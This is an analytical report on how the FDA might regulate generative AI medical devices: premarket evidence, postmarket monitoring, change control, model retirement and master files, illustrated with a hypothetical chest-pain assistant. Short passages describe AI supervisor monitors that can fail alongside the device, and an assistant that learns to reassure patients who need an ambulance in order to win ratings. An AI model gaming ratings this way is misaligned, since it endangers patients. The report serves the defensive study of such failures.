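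The American Hospital Association's position is closer to the radiologists'. It told the FDA in a separate consultation that bias, hallucinations and drift are "not yet fully accounted for in existing medical device frameworks". Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, also thinks the existing rules predate generative AI, but he sees enforcement discretion as a way for the FDA to work with selected companies. Limbic is in the pilot, which may make him more favorable to this approach.

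The lack of authorized generative devices doesn't show who is right. The routes may be unsuited to these products, or companies may have held back because they don't know what evidence the FDA wants. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many makers applied and why their applications failed, but the FDA publishes little about unsuccessful applications.

UpDoc's experience supports AdvaMed's view for narrow products. Its 510(k) succeeded because the maker limited the conversation to collecting data and passing on instructions. The De Novo route can probably handle somewhat broader products, as long as the maker can state what the device is for and the FDA can write special controls for it. Lenz points out that existing guidance already lets makers fill gaps in PMA and De Novo applications with data collected after sale, though the FDA has been reluctant to use this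 flexibility. Makers can't count on flexibility that reviewers rarely grant, so the radiologists have a point even where the written rules are adequate.

No route fits a product that will discuss whatever medical subject a user raises. A 510(k) requires the same intended use as a device already legally on the market, a De Novo requires a definable device type, and even a PMA requires a stated use for which the maker can prove safety and effectiveness. A fourth route wouldn't solve this, because the FDA would still have to know what the product is for before deciding whether it works. The maker would have to limit the product, or divide it into functions and supply evidence for each.

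The FDA has shown some reluctance to make the routes easier for established companies. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, reported that the agency had denied a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, that would have made it easier for large developers of AI devices to market their products. A company's record with earlier devices is some evidence of the quality of its procedures, but much weaker evidence that a new generative function gives safe advice.

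The FDA could help most by publishing examples of acceptable evidence for a few generative functions, such as drafting a radiology report or advising patients how urgently they need care. Device makers would have a clearer idea of what evidence to provide, and radiologists could see whether the tests covered the errors they worry about. The FDA could also ask the first makers for permission to publish more of their test plans than it did for UpDoc, especially the error rates at the points where a language model passes information to the rest of the device.

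## Monitoring performance after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept less evidence before a generative AI device is sold and rely more on postmarket monitoring, which means checking how the device performs once people are using it. Innolitics quotes the agency asking whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks, and Question 18 invites views on this tradeoff. Arnold & Porter attributes the idea to the difficulty of fully evaluating open-ended, changing systems before sale.

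### The case for the trade

Innolitics proposed this trade to the FDA's advisers in November 2024 and still makes the fullest case for it. A premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch. The device's maker has to pay for the study before earning anything, and the cost can bankrupt it. Monitoring continues as the patients and the software change, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that the trade would save makers time and money and give the FDA more evidence.

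Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound for questions that nobody can answer before launch. For example, a premarket study can't show how the chest-pain assistant will perform after a hospital closes its walk-in clinic, or whether patients will trust it too much after a year of good answers.

The argument is weaker for questions that a maker could answer before launch. To show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the maker needs to test it on 299 emergencies without a miss. Suppose the FDA let the maker start selling after 100 and collect the other 199 in use. The first 100 would support only a claim that the assistant misses fewer than 3%. An assistant that really misses 2.5% has about an 8% chance of passing this shorter test, and it would then give dangerous advice in about five of the next 199 emergencies. In a shadow deployment,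 the maker could learn from the same 199 patients while a nurse advised them.

Whether those five misses are acceptable depends on what the patients would have done without the assistant. If they would have wrongly stayed at home in 5% of emergencies, an early launch would have prevented about five misses, but if they could have called a good nurse line, it would probably have caused some misses. The FDA would therefore need reasonable evidence of benefit before agreeing to an early launch, even if it accepted a rough estimate of the miss rate.

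Innolitics adds that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would get the monitoring without giving up any premarket evidence. Trading that evidence for monitoring would change the behavior only of less serious manufacturers, which are the most likely to neglect the monitoring they promised.

### How often promised studies get finished

The FDA has long required makers of some high-risk devices to run studies after approval, and many of these studies are never finished. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* followed devices approved in 2010 and 2011. Within eight to ten years of approval, about a third of their postmarket studies had finished and reported results. More than 40% were still running, had stopped early or had an unknown status. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical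 devices* also puts the figure at one in three for FDA-required studies, though it may rely partly on the same data. An expert quoted in the review described the incentive to run proper trials after approval as "so low".

Results from smaller and more recent samples are mixed. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* found ten postmarket studies of devices that had won extra Medicare payments. By September 2024, five were complete, two were running, two were delayed and one had stopped early. The completed studies took a median of three years. *High-risk Therapeutic Devices Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, among devices approved from 2016 to 2021, only one of the required studies that enrolled children had been completed.

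The studies that do produce results can reveal serious problems. One trial found that a gel injected into arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo. Researchers halted a trial of a brain aneurysm device because so many patients died or became dependent on care. Doctors had already been using both approved products for years.

This record is only a partial guide to generative AI. Most of the studies concerned implants and other physical devices, and researchers had to recruit patients and follow them for years. Software can record every conversation automatically, so monitoring it should be cheaper and faster. But companies have much the same incentives, because an unfavorable result threatens a product that is already earning money. A three-year study would also be of limited use if the maker replaced the foundation model several times during it.

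Lenz has found the FDA reluctant to make this trade in the past, and suggests that accepting it for generative AI might lead the agency to accept it for other devices. The trade would also reduce evidence that is already limited. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that most AI devices reached the market through 510(k)s, which don't require a prospective study of clinical effectiveness.

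Some evidence suggests that testing before sale prevents problems later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

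The trade would be safer if the maker had to earn each expansion. It could start the chest-pain assistant in a few hospitals, with a nurse checking every chat in which the assistant told a patient to stay at home, and add hospitals only after reporting results. If the maker missed a report, its permission to expand would lapse automatically, so the FDA would not have to pull a product that hospitals already depended on.

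### Repeating the benchmark

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a device. The first is to repeat the premarket benchmark on a schedule and after a trigger such as a new underlying model. Wilson Sonsini notes that the maker would compare the results with thresholds set in advance. The schedule matters because, as Lenz explains, the FDA's quality rules require a maker to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but a generative device can get worse without such a change.

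The maker would save the test cases, grading method and results from the premarket benchmark. Each time it repeated the benchmark, it would run the device exactly as patients use it, including the retrieved documents and guardrails. It would then compare the new answers with the old ones and, if the new ones were worse, follow a plan for responding.

Comparing the answers case by case is much more sensitive than comparing total scores. Suppose the assistant's score on 1,000 cases falls from 97% to 96%. If the two scores came from separate sets of cases, chance could easily explain the difference. But because the cases are the same, the maker can see how individual answers changed. For example, 12 might have gone from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right. If nothing had changed in the assistant, random variation in its answers would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of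 the time.

In 2024, Innolitics proposed testing devices every night. A language model would generate test data suited to each site, software would establish the right answers, and comparing them with the device's output would reveal drift. Testing this often could catch an unannounced model update within a day. But if each test had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the maker would get about seven a year, and its staff might start to ignore them. To reduce false alarms, the maker could require the same failure on two consecutive nights before raising an alarm.

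A fixed benchmark can't detect changes outside the device. If the walk-in clinic closes and the answer key still lists it as a good place to go, the assistant will pass the test every night while sending patients there. The maker has to update some of the cases, and should run the old and new sets on the same version of the device to see whether a change in score comes from the new cases or from the device.

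### Having clinicians review real conversations

In the FDA's second method, qualified, independent clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance. This can reveal problems that the test cases didn't cover. A reviewer might notice, for instance, that the device gives jet lag advice to patients who mention a recent long flight but doesn't ask them about a blood clot.

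The choice of sample largely determines what the reviewers can find. If 2% of the assistant's chats are emergencies and it misses 3% of those, a random sample of 100 chats has only about a 6% chance of containing a missed emergency. The maker should therefore look for likely emergencies, for example by checking hospital records for patients admitted within two days of a chat. It would still need a smaller random sample to estimate the rate of ordinary problems such as confusing advice or needless alarm.

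Reviewers also need to know what happened to the patient, but knowing the outcome can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was. To limit this bias, they could judge the conversation first, then see the outcome and record whether it changes their view.

### How quickly reviewers would notice a decline

Suppose reviewers check 100 of the assistant's emergency chats each month and raise an alarm if they find four or more missed emergencies. The assistant normally misses 1% of emergencies but misses 3% after a change in the foundation model. The table shows the chance of an alarm under this rule and three alternatives, assuming the chats are independent.

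| Emergency chats checked each month | Misses that raise an alarm | Alarm in a given month after the rise to 3% | False alarm in a given month at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 100 | 4 | 35% | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 8 | 68% | 1% |

With the four-miss rule, the reviewers would take almost three months on average to raise an alarm. They would have a 27% chance of raising no alarm for three months and a 7% chance of raising none for six. Lowering the threshold to three misses would catch the problem sooner but produce a false alarm about once a year. Only a larger sample would both speed up detection and reduce false alarms.

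The maker could also add up results across months. Three misses a month for three months would never trigger the four-miss rule, but nine misses in 300 chats would happen less than 1% of the time if the true miss rate were still 1%.

The harm from a late alarm depends on how many people use the device. If the 100 chats are all the emergencies the assistant handles, the rise causes two extra misses a month, or about six before a typical alarm. If the assistant handles 10,000 emergencies a month and reviewers still check only 100, the alarm takes just as long but comes after about 570 extra misses. A maker should therefore have to review more chats as its product spreads, even though a larger sample isn't statistically necessary for any single month.

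An alarm is also only a reason to investigate, since four misses can happen by chance. The maker might check another 200 chats before concluding that the assistant has become worse. Meanwhile, nurses could call back patients the assistant had told to stay home.

### Checking for drift

The third method uses statistics to look for drift. The maker chooses measurements that a computer can make on every chat, such as the patient's age, the length of the messages, how often retrieval fails and how often the assistant recommends emergency care. It records each one's normal range and investigates when one moves outside it.

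These checks can be much faster than clinician review. With 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the assistant sends about 21.6% of its users to hospital. Over 5,000 chats a month, chance alone would rarely push that figure below 19.8% or above 23.3%. If an update made the assistant more reassuring, it might miss 3% of emergencies instead of 1%, and needlessly send 17% of other patients to hospital instead of 20%. The share of users sent to hospital would then fall to 18.6%, and the check would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first month.

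If the assistant misses more emergencies but its advice to everyone else stays the same, the share sent to hospital falls by only 0.04 percentage points, which is too small a change for any check on this figure to detect. Drift checks are therefore good at finding broad changes in behavior but can't replace a review of the rare cases that matter most.

They can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In a bad flu season, more patients will have chest pain from coughing, and the assistant should send a smaller share of them to hospital. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such a change in the population from a change in what the same information means. If a new drug started causing dangerous chest pain in young adults, their messages might look the same as before, but the right advice would be different. Checks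 on the messages would miss this, so the maker would also need data on what happened to patients.

### AI systems that supervise the device

In Question 20, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. A supervisory agent is a separate AI system that reads the device's conversations and flags those that look unsafe. It could run after a conversation to choose cases for clinicians to review, or during one to stop a dangerous answer before the patient sees it.

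A supervisor could help clinicians find many more missed emergencies. Suppose the chest-pain assistant has 5,000 chats a month, including 100 emergencies, and misses three of them. A supervisor that catches 90% of the misses and wrongly flags 2% of the other chats would flag about 103 chats. Clinicians would typically find two or three of the missed emergencies by reading those, but would usually find none by reading 103 random chats.

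The FDA also asks how to evaluate the supervisor. One way is to insert conversations with known errors among the real ones each month and count how many the supervisor flags. If it catches 180 out of 200, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 85% and 94%. The maker also has to count false alarms. Clinicians have to read some of the chats the supervisor passed, because the inserted errors include only mistakes somebody thought of.

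Like the AI graders in a benchmark, a supervisor may miss the same problems as the device, especially if both use the same foundation model. An update to the shared model could also weaken both at once, so that flags stay low while errors rise. The maker can reduce these risks by building the supervisor on another developer's model, and should keep the inserted test conversations secret from both developers.

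Having a second AI system check the supervisor, as Innolitics proposed for AI graders, can catch some errors, but it doesn't show that the second system is reliable. The maker eventually has to compare the AI's judgments with real patient outcomes or with the judgments of independent clinicians. A supervisor can't replace those clinicians, but it can greatly reduce the number of chats they read.

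### What adverse event reports catch

The FDA currently learns about many problems through adverse event reports, which it collects in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that reporting is voluntary for individual health professionals, patients and carers.

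Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their breakdown by product type gives about 82% for the top four. On either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices. The two products aren't necessarily unsafe, because their makers may report more diligently.

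The reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. About 91% concerned malfunctions. Only two concerned deaths, and both descriptions indicated that the device was not involved.

Even complete reports wouldn't show how often a device causes harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. These are percentages of reports, not of uses. Twenty reports about the chest-pain assistant would be alarming if it had handled 1,000 chats, but might be reassuring if it had handled ten million.

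A wrong sentence in a chat is especially unlikely to reach the database. Suppose the assistant tells a man that his chest pain is probably a pulled muscle, and he dies at home. For the death to be reported, his family has to know about the chat, suspect that it mattered, and tell the hospital or the maker. Someone there then has to decide that the advice may have contributed to his death, even though the software ran normally. If each of the four steps happened half the time, the FDA would hear of about one such death in 16.

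If the man survives because his wife ignores the advice and calls an ambulance, a report is even less likely. The maker would have to classify the answer as a malfunction, but Babic and colleagues argue that this category doesn't suit many AI problems. A device may perform poorly for one group of patients, or worse each year as its patients change, without malfunctioning at any particular moment.

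Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes a proposal from Oxford researchers to require feedback tools in the user interface of AI health products. These tools would make it easier to report confusing or plainly wrong answers. But a patient who is wrongly reassured has no reason to complain at the time. A message the next day asking how the patient is and whether they saw a doctor would probably reveal more of the dangerous errors, though the patients who fared worst are the least likely to reply.

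### What recalls add

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product. For software, this often means a fix. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorization. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching record in MAUDE or in a database of safety notices from 18 European countries, so an outsider could not have used these public reports to trace what led to the recalls.

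The most common problems among recalled devices were in how people used them, including failure to use the software as its maker expected. These problems affected 12 devices, while software faults affected 11 and wrong or unexpected output affected 10. Problems with use are a reason to monitor users as well as the AI, since repeating a benchmark won't detect that nurses have started using the chest-pain assistant for children.

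*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls may mean premarket testing missed problems that soon became obvious in use, but they may also mean makers find software faults quickly. Finding a problem early helps patients much less if fixing it takes years, and 59% of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

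These studies cover devices authorized by August 2024, when the FDA had authorized none that it counted as generative, so they can't measure how often generative devices will fail. They do show that the FDA would learn little about those failures if it relied on the present system.

### Responses to the trade and the methods

The FDA was discussing these problems before it published the paper. Its advisers spent the second day of their November 2024 meeting on performance after sale, and the chair saw the day as a chance to think about infrastructure and guardrails (Craven, 2024, *Generative AI*).

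In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on measuring the performance of all AI devices, and the industry's answers are a good indication of its current position. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed and several companies opposed universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed considered the existing quality rules robust enough and warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" additions could harm safety and innovation. 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association saw gaps in how the FDA monitors devices after deployment and asked for monitoring based on risk.

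AdvaMed is right that one method won't suit every device. Radiologists already check each summary that an AI tool drafts, so the tool's maker can count their corrections, but the maker of the chest-pain assistant needs a way to find out what happened to patients. However, current rules focus on changes that a maker decides to make, so Lenz's point about verification weakens the claim that those rules are enough. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the FDA earlier suggested that makers include a monitoring plan in their quality systems. Requiring every maker to have such a plan, but letting each choose its methods, would answer most of AdvaMed's objection.

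The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for requirements that rise gradually with risk, including controls after sale. Monitoring is easy to adjust to risk, because a maker can review 50, 100 or 300 chats a month. The provider groups that Vaidya describes would presumably leave much of this work to makers.

Makers have more reason to support the trade than strict monitoring, because the savings come before launch and the costs come later. The FDA could correct this by specifying, before it authorizes a device, how many conversations clinicians will review, how many misses will trigger an alarm, what the maker must do within a week of an alarm, and when it will publish the results. A maker that won't commit to these terms should have to provide the full evidence before sale.

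## Controlling changes to the device and its foundation model

The evidence a maker gathers before selling a device covers only one version of it, and the device usually changes afterward. The maker may correct a prompt, a hospital may edit a document the device uses, or the foundation model's developer may replace the model. The FDA has to decide which changes makers may release on their own and how they should handle changes they didn't choose.

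### What can change and who starts it

Arnold & Porter lists three sources of change that the discussion paper describes. The device maker may update or retrain its software, the model may keep changing during use, or a third-party developer may update the foundation model. The table gives hypothetical examples for the chest-pain assistant.

| Part | Possible change | Who usually starts it |
|---|---|---|
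| Foundation model | A new version judges vague symptoms differently | The model's developer |
| Prompt | A shorter prompt speeds up replies but drops a question about breathlessness | The device maker |
| Retrieved documents | A revised leaflet gives different advice on when to call an ambulance | The device maker or the hospital |
| Guardrails | A stricter filter blocks patients who mention cocaine, which can cause heart attacks | The device maker or the model's developer |
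| Code that runs the parts in order | The assistant searches for advice before it asks the patient's age | The device maker |
| User interface | The instruction to call an ambulance moves below a "read more" button | The device maker |

The hospital may control the documents that the assistant retrieves, but it isn't among the three origins. A maker that lets hospitals edit those documents needs a way to learn of each edit before patients receive the new advice.

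If a system keeps learning, it changes without anyone deciding to release an update. For example, if the assistant adjusted itself after every chat to get better ratings from patients, it could gradually learn to reassure people who need an ambulance, because many patients like reassurance. The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device that learns continuously. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by freezing the model and training each new version separately, so that it has a fixed version to test.

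### From a written record to prior authorization

The FDA is considering a range of controls on changes. The least strict would only require the maker to record the change in its quality management system, the procedures it must follow for designing and producing devices. The strictest would require the maker to get FDA authorization before releasing the change.

Under current rules, the maker of a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change requires a new filing and records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can later dispute.

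That judgment is hard to make for a generative device because the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Replacing "always mention emergency care" with "mention emergency care when relevant" changes a few words of the prompt, but it could lead the assistant to leave out a warning that a patient needs. A complete redesign of the colors and logo might not affect the advice. It would make more sense to sort changes by how they affect the results when the maker repeats its tests than by which part the maker edited.

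Hall Render explains that the premarket assessment could serve as the baseline for those tests. A fixed baseline helps the maker detect small losses that add up over several updates. Suppose each of four updates raises the share of emergencies that the assistant misses by half a percentage point. In a test of 300 emergencies, the first update would raise the expected number of misses from 3 to 4.5, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, it might never notice a problem. After the fourth update, a comparison with the original would show about nine misses instead of three.

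Lenz suggests that the FDA may also need to update its quality system regulation. An unannounced update by the foundation model's developer might not count as a change to the device maker's design, and so might not trigger repeat verification, even if it changes what patients read.

### What a change control plan contains

The predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorizes along with the device, is a middle option. The agency announced guidance on these plans for AI devices in the Federal Register (2024) and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

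- The description of modifications lists each change specifically enough for someone to test it. It also covers whether software makes the change automatically and whether every site receives it.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set pass marks and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

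The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A plan for the chest-pain assistant might let the maker load new editions of two named clinical guidelines if the assistant passes its emergency tests again. The plan could not let the maker extend the assistant to headaches.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* concludes that a plan can substantially shorten the time it takes to release repeated improvements, as long as the company carries them out exactly as planned. For example, if the protocol requires a month of shadow deployment, the company can't stop after two weeks because it is short of time and still rely on the plan.

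It is hard to tell how common such plans have become, because the agency's public list of AI devices has not marked which products have one. UpDoc has such a plan, but it doesn't allow a language model to choose the dose.

### Why a new foundation model strains the plan

A maker can list the guidelines it expects to update, but not the changes another company will make to its foundation model two years from now. Hall Render sees a tension between plans that depend on changes defined in advance and systems that may evolve in ways nobody can fully specify. New foundation models, revised prompts and different retrieval methods all create this problem. Changes to the foundation model seem the hardest to plan for, since the maker at least writes its own prompts.

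A PCCP could specify the tests that a new model must pass instead of the changes the maker will make. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the head of Innolitics described a PCCP as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first and then work on the code until it passes. With this kind of plan, the maker could install any later model that meets the pass marks the FDA has authorized.

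This approach is attractive because it tests what patients receive. But the tests cover only the dangers their writers anticipated. A model from 2028 might interpret photographs, remember earlier chats or call other software, and a benchmark from 2026 would probably not cover these abilities. The new model could pass every old test and still interpret a photograph of an electrocardiogram, which the maker never meant the assistant to do.

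A narrower plan could cover many ordinary model replacements. It might allow only a version identified by its date, from the same developer, with images, memory and outside tools switched off. It could set separate limits for missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital trips, and require new test cases written after the model's release. If the replacement needed a change outside the plan, such as a different way of asking questions, the maker would have to return to the FDA.

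### When a supplier retires the model

If the developer gives 90 days' notice that it will retire the model version the chest-pain assistant runs on, the device maker's options depend largely on what it arranged beforehand.

The first protection is to fix the model version. Developers often offer a general model name that always leads to the newest release, and a dated name that leads to one particular release. An assistant that uses the general name can change overnight. Using the dated name, called version pinning, keeps the model the same until the developer withdraws it. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes now. Makers should also ask for notice of changes to the developer's filters, the software that screens the model's inputs or answers, because these changes can alter how a fixed model behaves.

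The contract also determines how much time the maker has. The assistant's maker might need two weeks to choose a replacement and four to adapt the prompt and repeat the benchmark. A shadow deployment of about 15,000 chats, if the maker wants one, would add three months at 5,000 chats a month. If the FDA then takes 85 days to review the change, as it did for UpDoc's original application, the whole process would take about seven months, not including the time to write the application.

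Developers have usually offered less in their public terms. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw its GPT-4.5 preview from its developer service, though it had given users of the older GPT-4-32k a full year. Google kept one stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on its cloud platform for a year, until September 2025. Such terms vary by model and can change, so a device maker should rely on its own contract.

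A model that is available for only a year leaves the maker little time to sell an assistant built on it, even with plenty of notice. If the maker adopts the model on the day of its release, spends six months building and testing the assistant, and waits 85 days for the FDA's decision, it has about three months of sales before the model is withdrawn. The maker therefore needs to start testing the next model while the FDA is still reviewing the assistant built on the current one.

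A maker that tests several replacement models and picks the one with the best results can overrate that model. Suppose it tests four models, each with a true miss rate of 1% for emergencies. Each has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 emergency cases without a miss, but if their errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The maker should use one set of cases to choose the model and a new set to confirm the choice.

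It also needs to check which cases the new model gets wrong. Suppose the old model missed 10 of 1,000 emergencies and the new one misses 8. The total has improved, but five of those eight may be cases the old model handled correctly. If all five involve young women with nausea and fatigue, the maker has made the assistant more dangerous for them.

The maker then decides whether to file. If an authorized PCCP covers the replacement and the model passes, the maker can release it and keep the records. Without one, the maker would very probably need a new 510(k), because the model judges urgency and a wrong judgment could kill someone. A maker whose model only collects facts for fixed rules would have a better argument for documenting the change internally, but would still need to show that the new model records the facts as accurately as the old one.

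A new filing can interrupt service if the old model is retired before the FDA finishes its review. If the review takes 85 days, a maker with 90 days' notice of the retirement would have only five days to spare, even if it filed on the first day. With 60 days' notice, it would lose the old model 25 days before it could release the new one. A hospital that relies on the assistant would need an alternative during that gap, such as a nurse line.

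If the new model causes problems after release, the maker would normally return to the earlier version. It can do so only while the old model is still available, so it should switch well before the retirement date and begin with a few hospitals. It also has to restore the prompt, guardrails and documents that went with the old model, because an old model with a new prompt could be worse than either complete version. If each of these four parts has an old and a new version, there are 16 possible combinations, and the maker may have tested only two of them.

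Once the developer has shut down the old model, the maker needs a different fallback. It could keep a second company's model tested and ready, or replace the chat with a short list of warning signs and a telephone number. The maker could also build on a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can be downloaded and run on the maker's own systems. No supplier can retire that copy, but the maker has to run and secure it, and may still want to replace it when better models appear.

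Hall Render suggests that companies review their contractual and technical controls for model versions, notice of changes, audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency planning. According to Covington, the FDA asks about both contracts and technical controls as ways to detect and respond to model updates. A small device maker may have little power to negotiate contract terms with a large AI developer, so it may have to rely mostly on technical controls, such as repeating the benchmark every night.

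### The foundation model master file

A device maker can use a contract to learn when a foundation model will change, but the contract may not let the maker see how the developer trained and tested the model. The FDA is considering a foundation model master file, which would give its reviewers some of that information without giving it to the device maker.

The FDA already accepts master files for devices. A supplier of a material or component can send the agency confidential details and authorize particular customers to cite them in their applications. Reviewers consult the file when an application refers to it, but the FDA doesn't approve the file itself.

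In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea with a similar arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or methods to the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs that information to assess a drug that uses the capsules.

A foundation model's developer or a platform provider that offers the model to others could file voluntarily. A device maker could cite the file only with the holder's permission. The table lists the file's possible contents, drawn from the summaries by Hall Render and Innolitics, with examples of how each might help a reviewer assess the chest-pain assistant.

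| Possible content | How a reviewer might use it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and supported uses | Check whether the maker is using the model in a way its developer supports |
| Origin of the training data | Look for signs that the maker's test cases were in the training data |
| Known limitations and failures in healthcare | Ask the maker to test for those failures in the assistant |
| Benchmark results, including results for subgroups | Find patient groups that need more test cases |
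| Safety guardrails | See which refusals come from the developer and which from the maker |
| Commitments to give notice of updates, and availability of audit logs | Judge whether the maker could detect and investigate a change |

Information on the training data could be especially useful because the maker can't obtain it by testing. If the file showed that the developer had trained the model on a public set of chest-pain cases, the reviewer could discount a high score on those cases.

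The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The same model might write the assistant's questions, summarize hospital letters and help a student with homework. The FDA can't judge whether the model is safe and effective without knowing which task it will perform, for whom and with what safeguards. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to show independently that their own products are safe and effective.

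A file would also need frequent updates. If it describes one version of the model and the device runs a newer one, the reviewer may rely on results that no longer apply. The developer could file a separate section for each version and tell the FDA when it retires a version. The maker would still need its own contract clause requiring notice, since it might never see a promise the developer makes in a confidential file.

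### Whether developers would file

The FDA doubts that developers would take part. In Question 25, as quoted by Innolitics, it refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Developers would have to prepare the file, keep it current and answer reviewers' questions, though medical devices may bring in only a small part of their revenue. They might also worry that details of their training data could help competitors or people suing them.

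Confidentiality reduces this worry but may not remove it. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, discusses master files for AI models used in drug development. It warns prospective holders that some information about drug master files is public. It also says that, under draft FDA guidance, a company proposing one type of drug master file should explain what the file will contain and why the information is confidential. These are rules for drugs, but an AI developer would want to know before filing whether device files would face similar conditions.

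Developers also have commercial reasons to file. If 30 device makers ask a developer the same questions about training data, one file could replace 30 sets of answers. Innolitics thinks helping device makers through FDA review could set a developer apart from its competitors. It also suggests that developers put the relevant information in their public model cards. A public card would be better than a confidential file for anything the developer is willing to reveal, because device makers could read the card themselves.

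Simply having the option to file may not persuade many developers to do so. Innolitics reports that the FDA had already suggested the master file program, in minutes from a 2024 meeting about a planned application, for a model used as a component of another company's device. The FDA could make filing more attractive by publishing a short list of required contents and explaining which questions device makers wouldn't have to answer if they cited a complete file. Device makers would have little reason to press their suppliers for a file if citing it didn't reduce their work or shorten the review.

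The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, which would count against requiring a new application every time a model is replaced. Its letter draws partly on a July 2026 roundtable with more than 50 leaders from government, industry and healthcare. The Chamber's members have partly opposing interests, since device makers benefit from long notice and detailed disclosure, while model developers bear much of the burden of providing them.

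Before the FDA published its paper, AdvaMed had defended the existing quality rules. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the FDA to check first whether existing oversight covers generative devices, but it also expected those rules to need "meaningful adaptation" for features such as drift and continuous learning. CTA's position better fits the problem of suppliers retiring models, because the existing rules require a maker to verify a change and decide whether to file but can't keep the supplier's old model running in the meantime.

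## Dividing responsibility among makers, hospitals and clinicians

A generative device can go wrong because of its maker, the supplier of its model, the hospital that installed it or the person using it. The FDA's discussion paper leaves open who should watch for which problem. Digital Health Insights reports that the agency asks what role healthcare institutions, clinicians, manufacturers and independent evaluators should play. It also asks what responsibility health systems have after they deploy a tool, and what to expect of vendors that don't own the foundation model inside their product.

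### What each party can see and do

The table applies these questions to the chest-pain assistant.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Its own tests, and chats from every hospital if its contracts allow | Correct the assistant, warn hospitals, withdraw it |
| Foundation model developer | How it trained and changed the model, but rarely what happened to patients | Give notice of changes, keep an old version running |
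| Hospital | Patient records, complaints, changes to its own clinics | Restrict the assistant or switch it off, train staff |
| Clinician | The patients who come in after using it | Correct the advice for one patient, report the error |
| Professional society | Reports from members at many hospitals | Set standards for practice, run a shared registry |
| Patient | What they did after the chat and how they felt | Seek other help, report what happened |

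Suppose the assistant tells a man to rest, and the next day an ambulance brings him to the hospital with a heart attack. The hospital has a record of the heart attack, the maker has a log of the advice, and the model developer knows it changed a safety filter that week. Nobody can connect these facts unless the hospital and the maker have agreed to match chats with patient records and the developer has told the maker about the filter change. The cardiologist who treats the man may never learn that he used the assistant.

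Patients often have the least information. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI was used in decisions or communications about their care. According to MedTech Dive, she said patients "have no idea" where this happens and need a structured way to give feedback. People who use the chest-pain assistant know they are talking to software, but a patient whose doctor relied on an AI summary may not know AI was involved, and would then have no reason to suspect it if the treatment went wrong.

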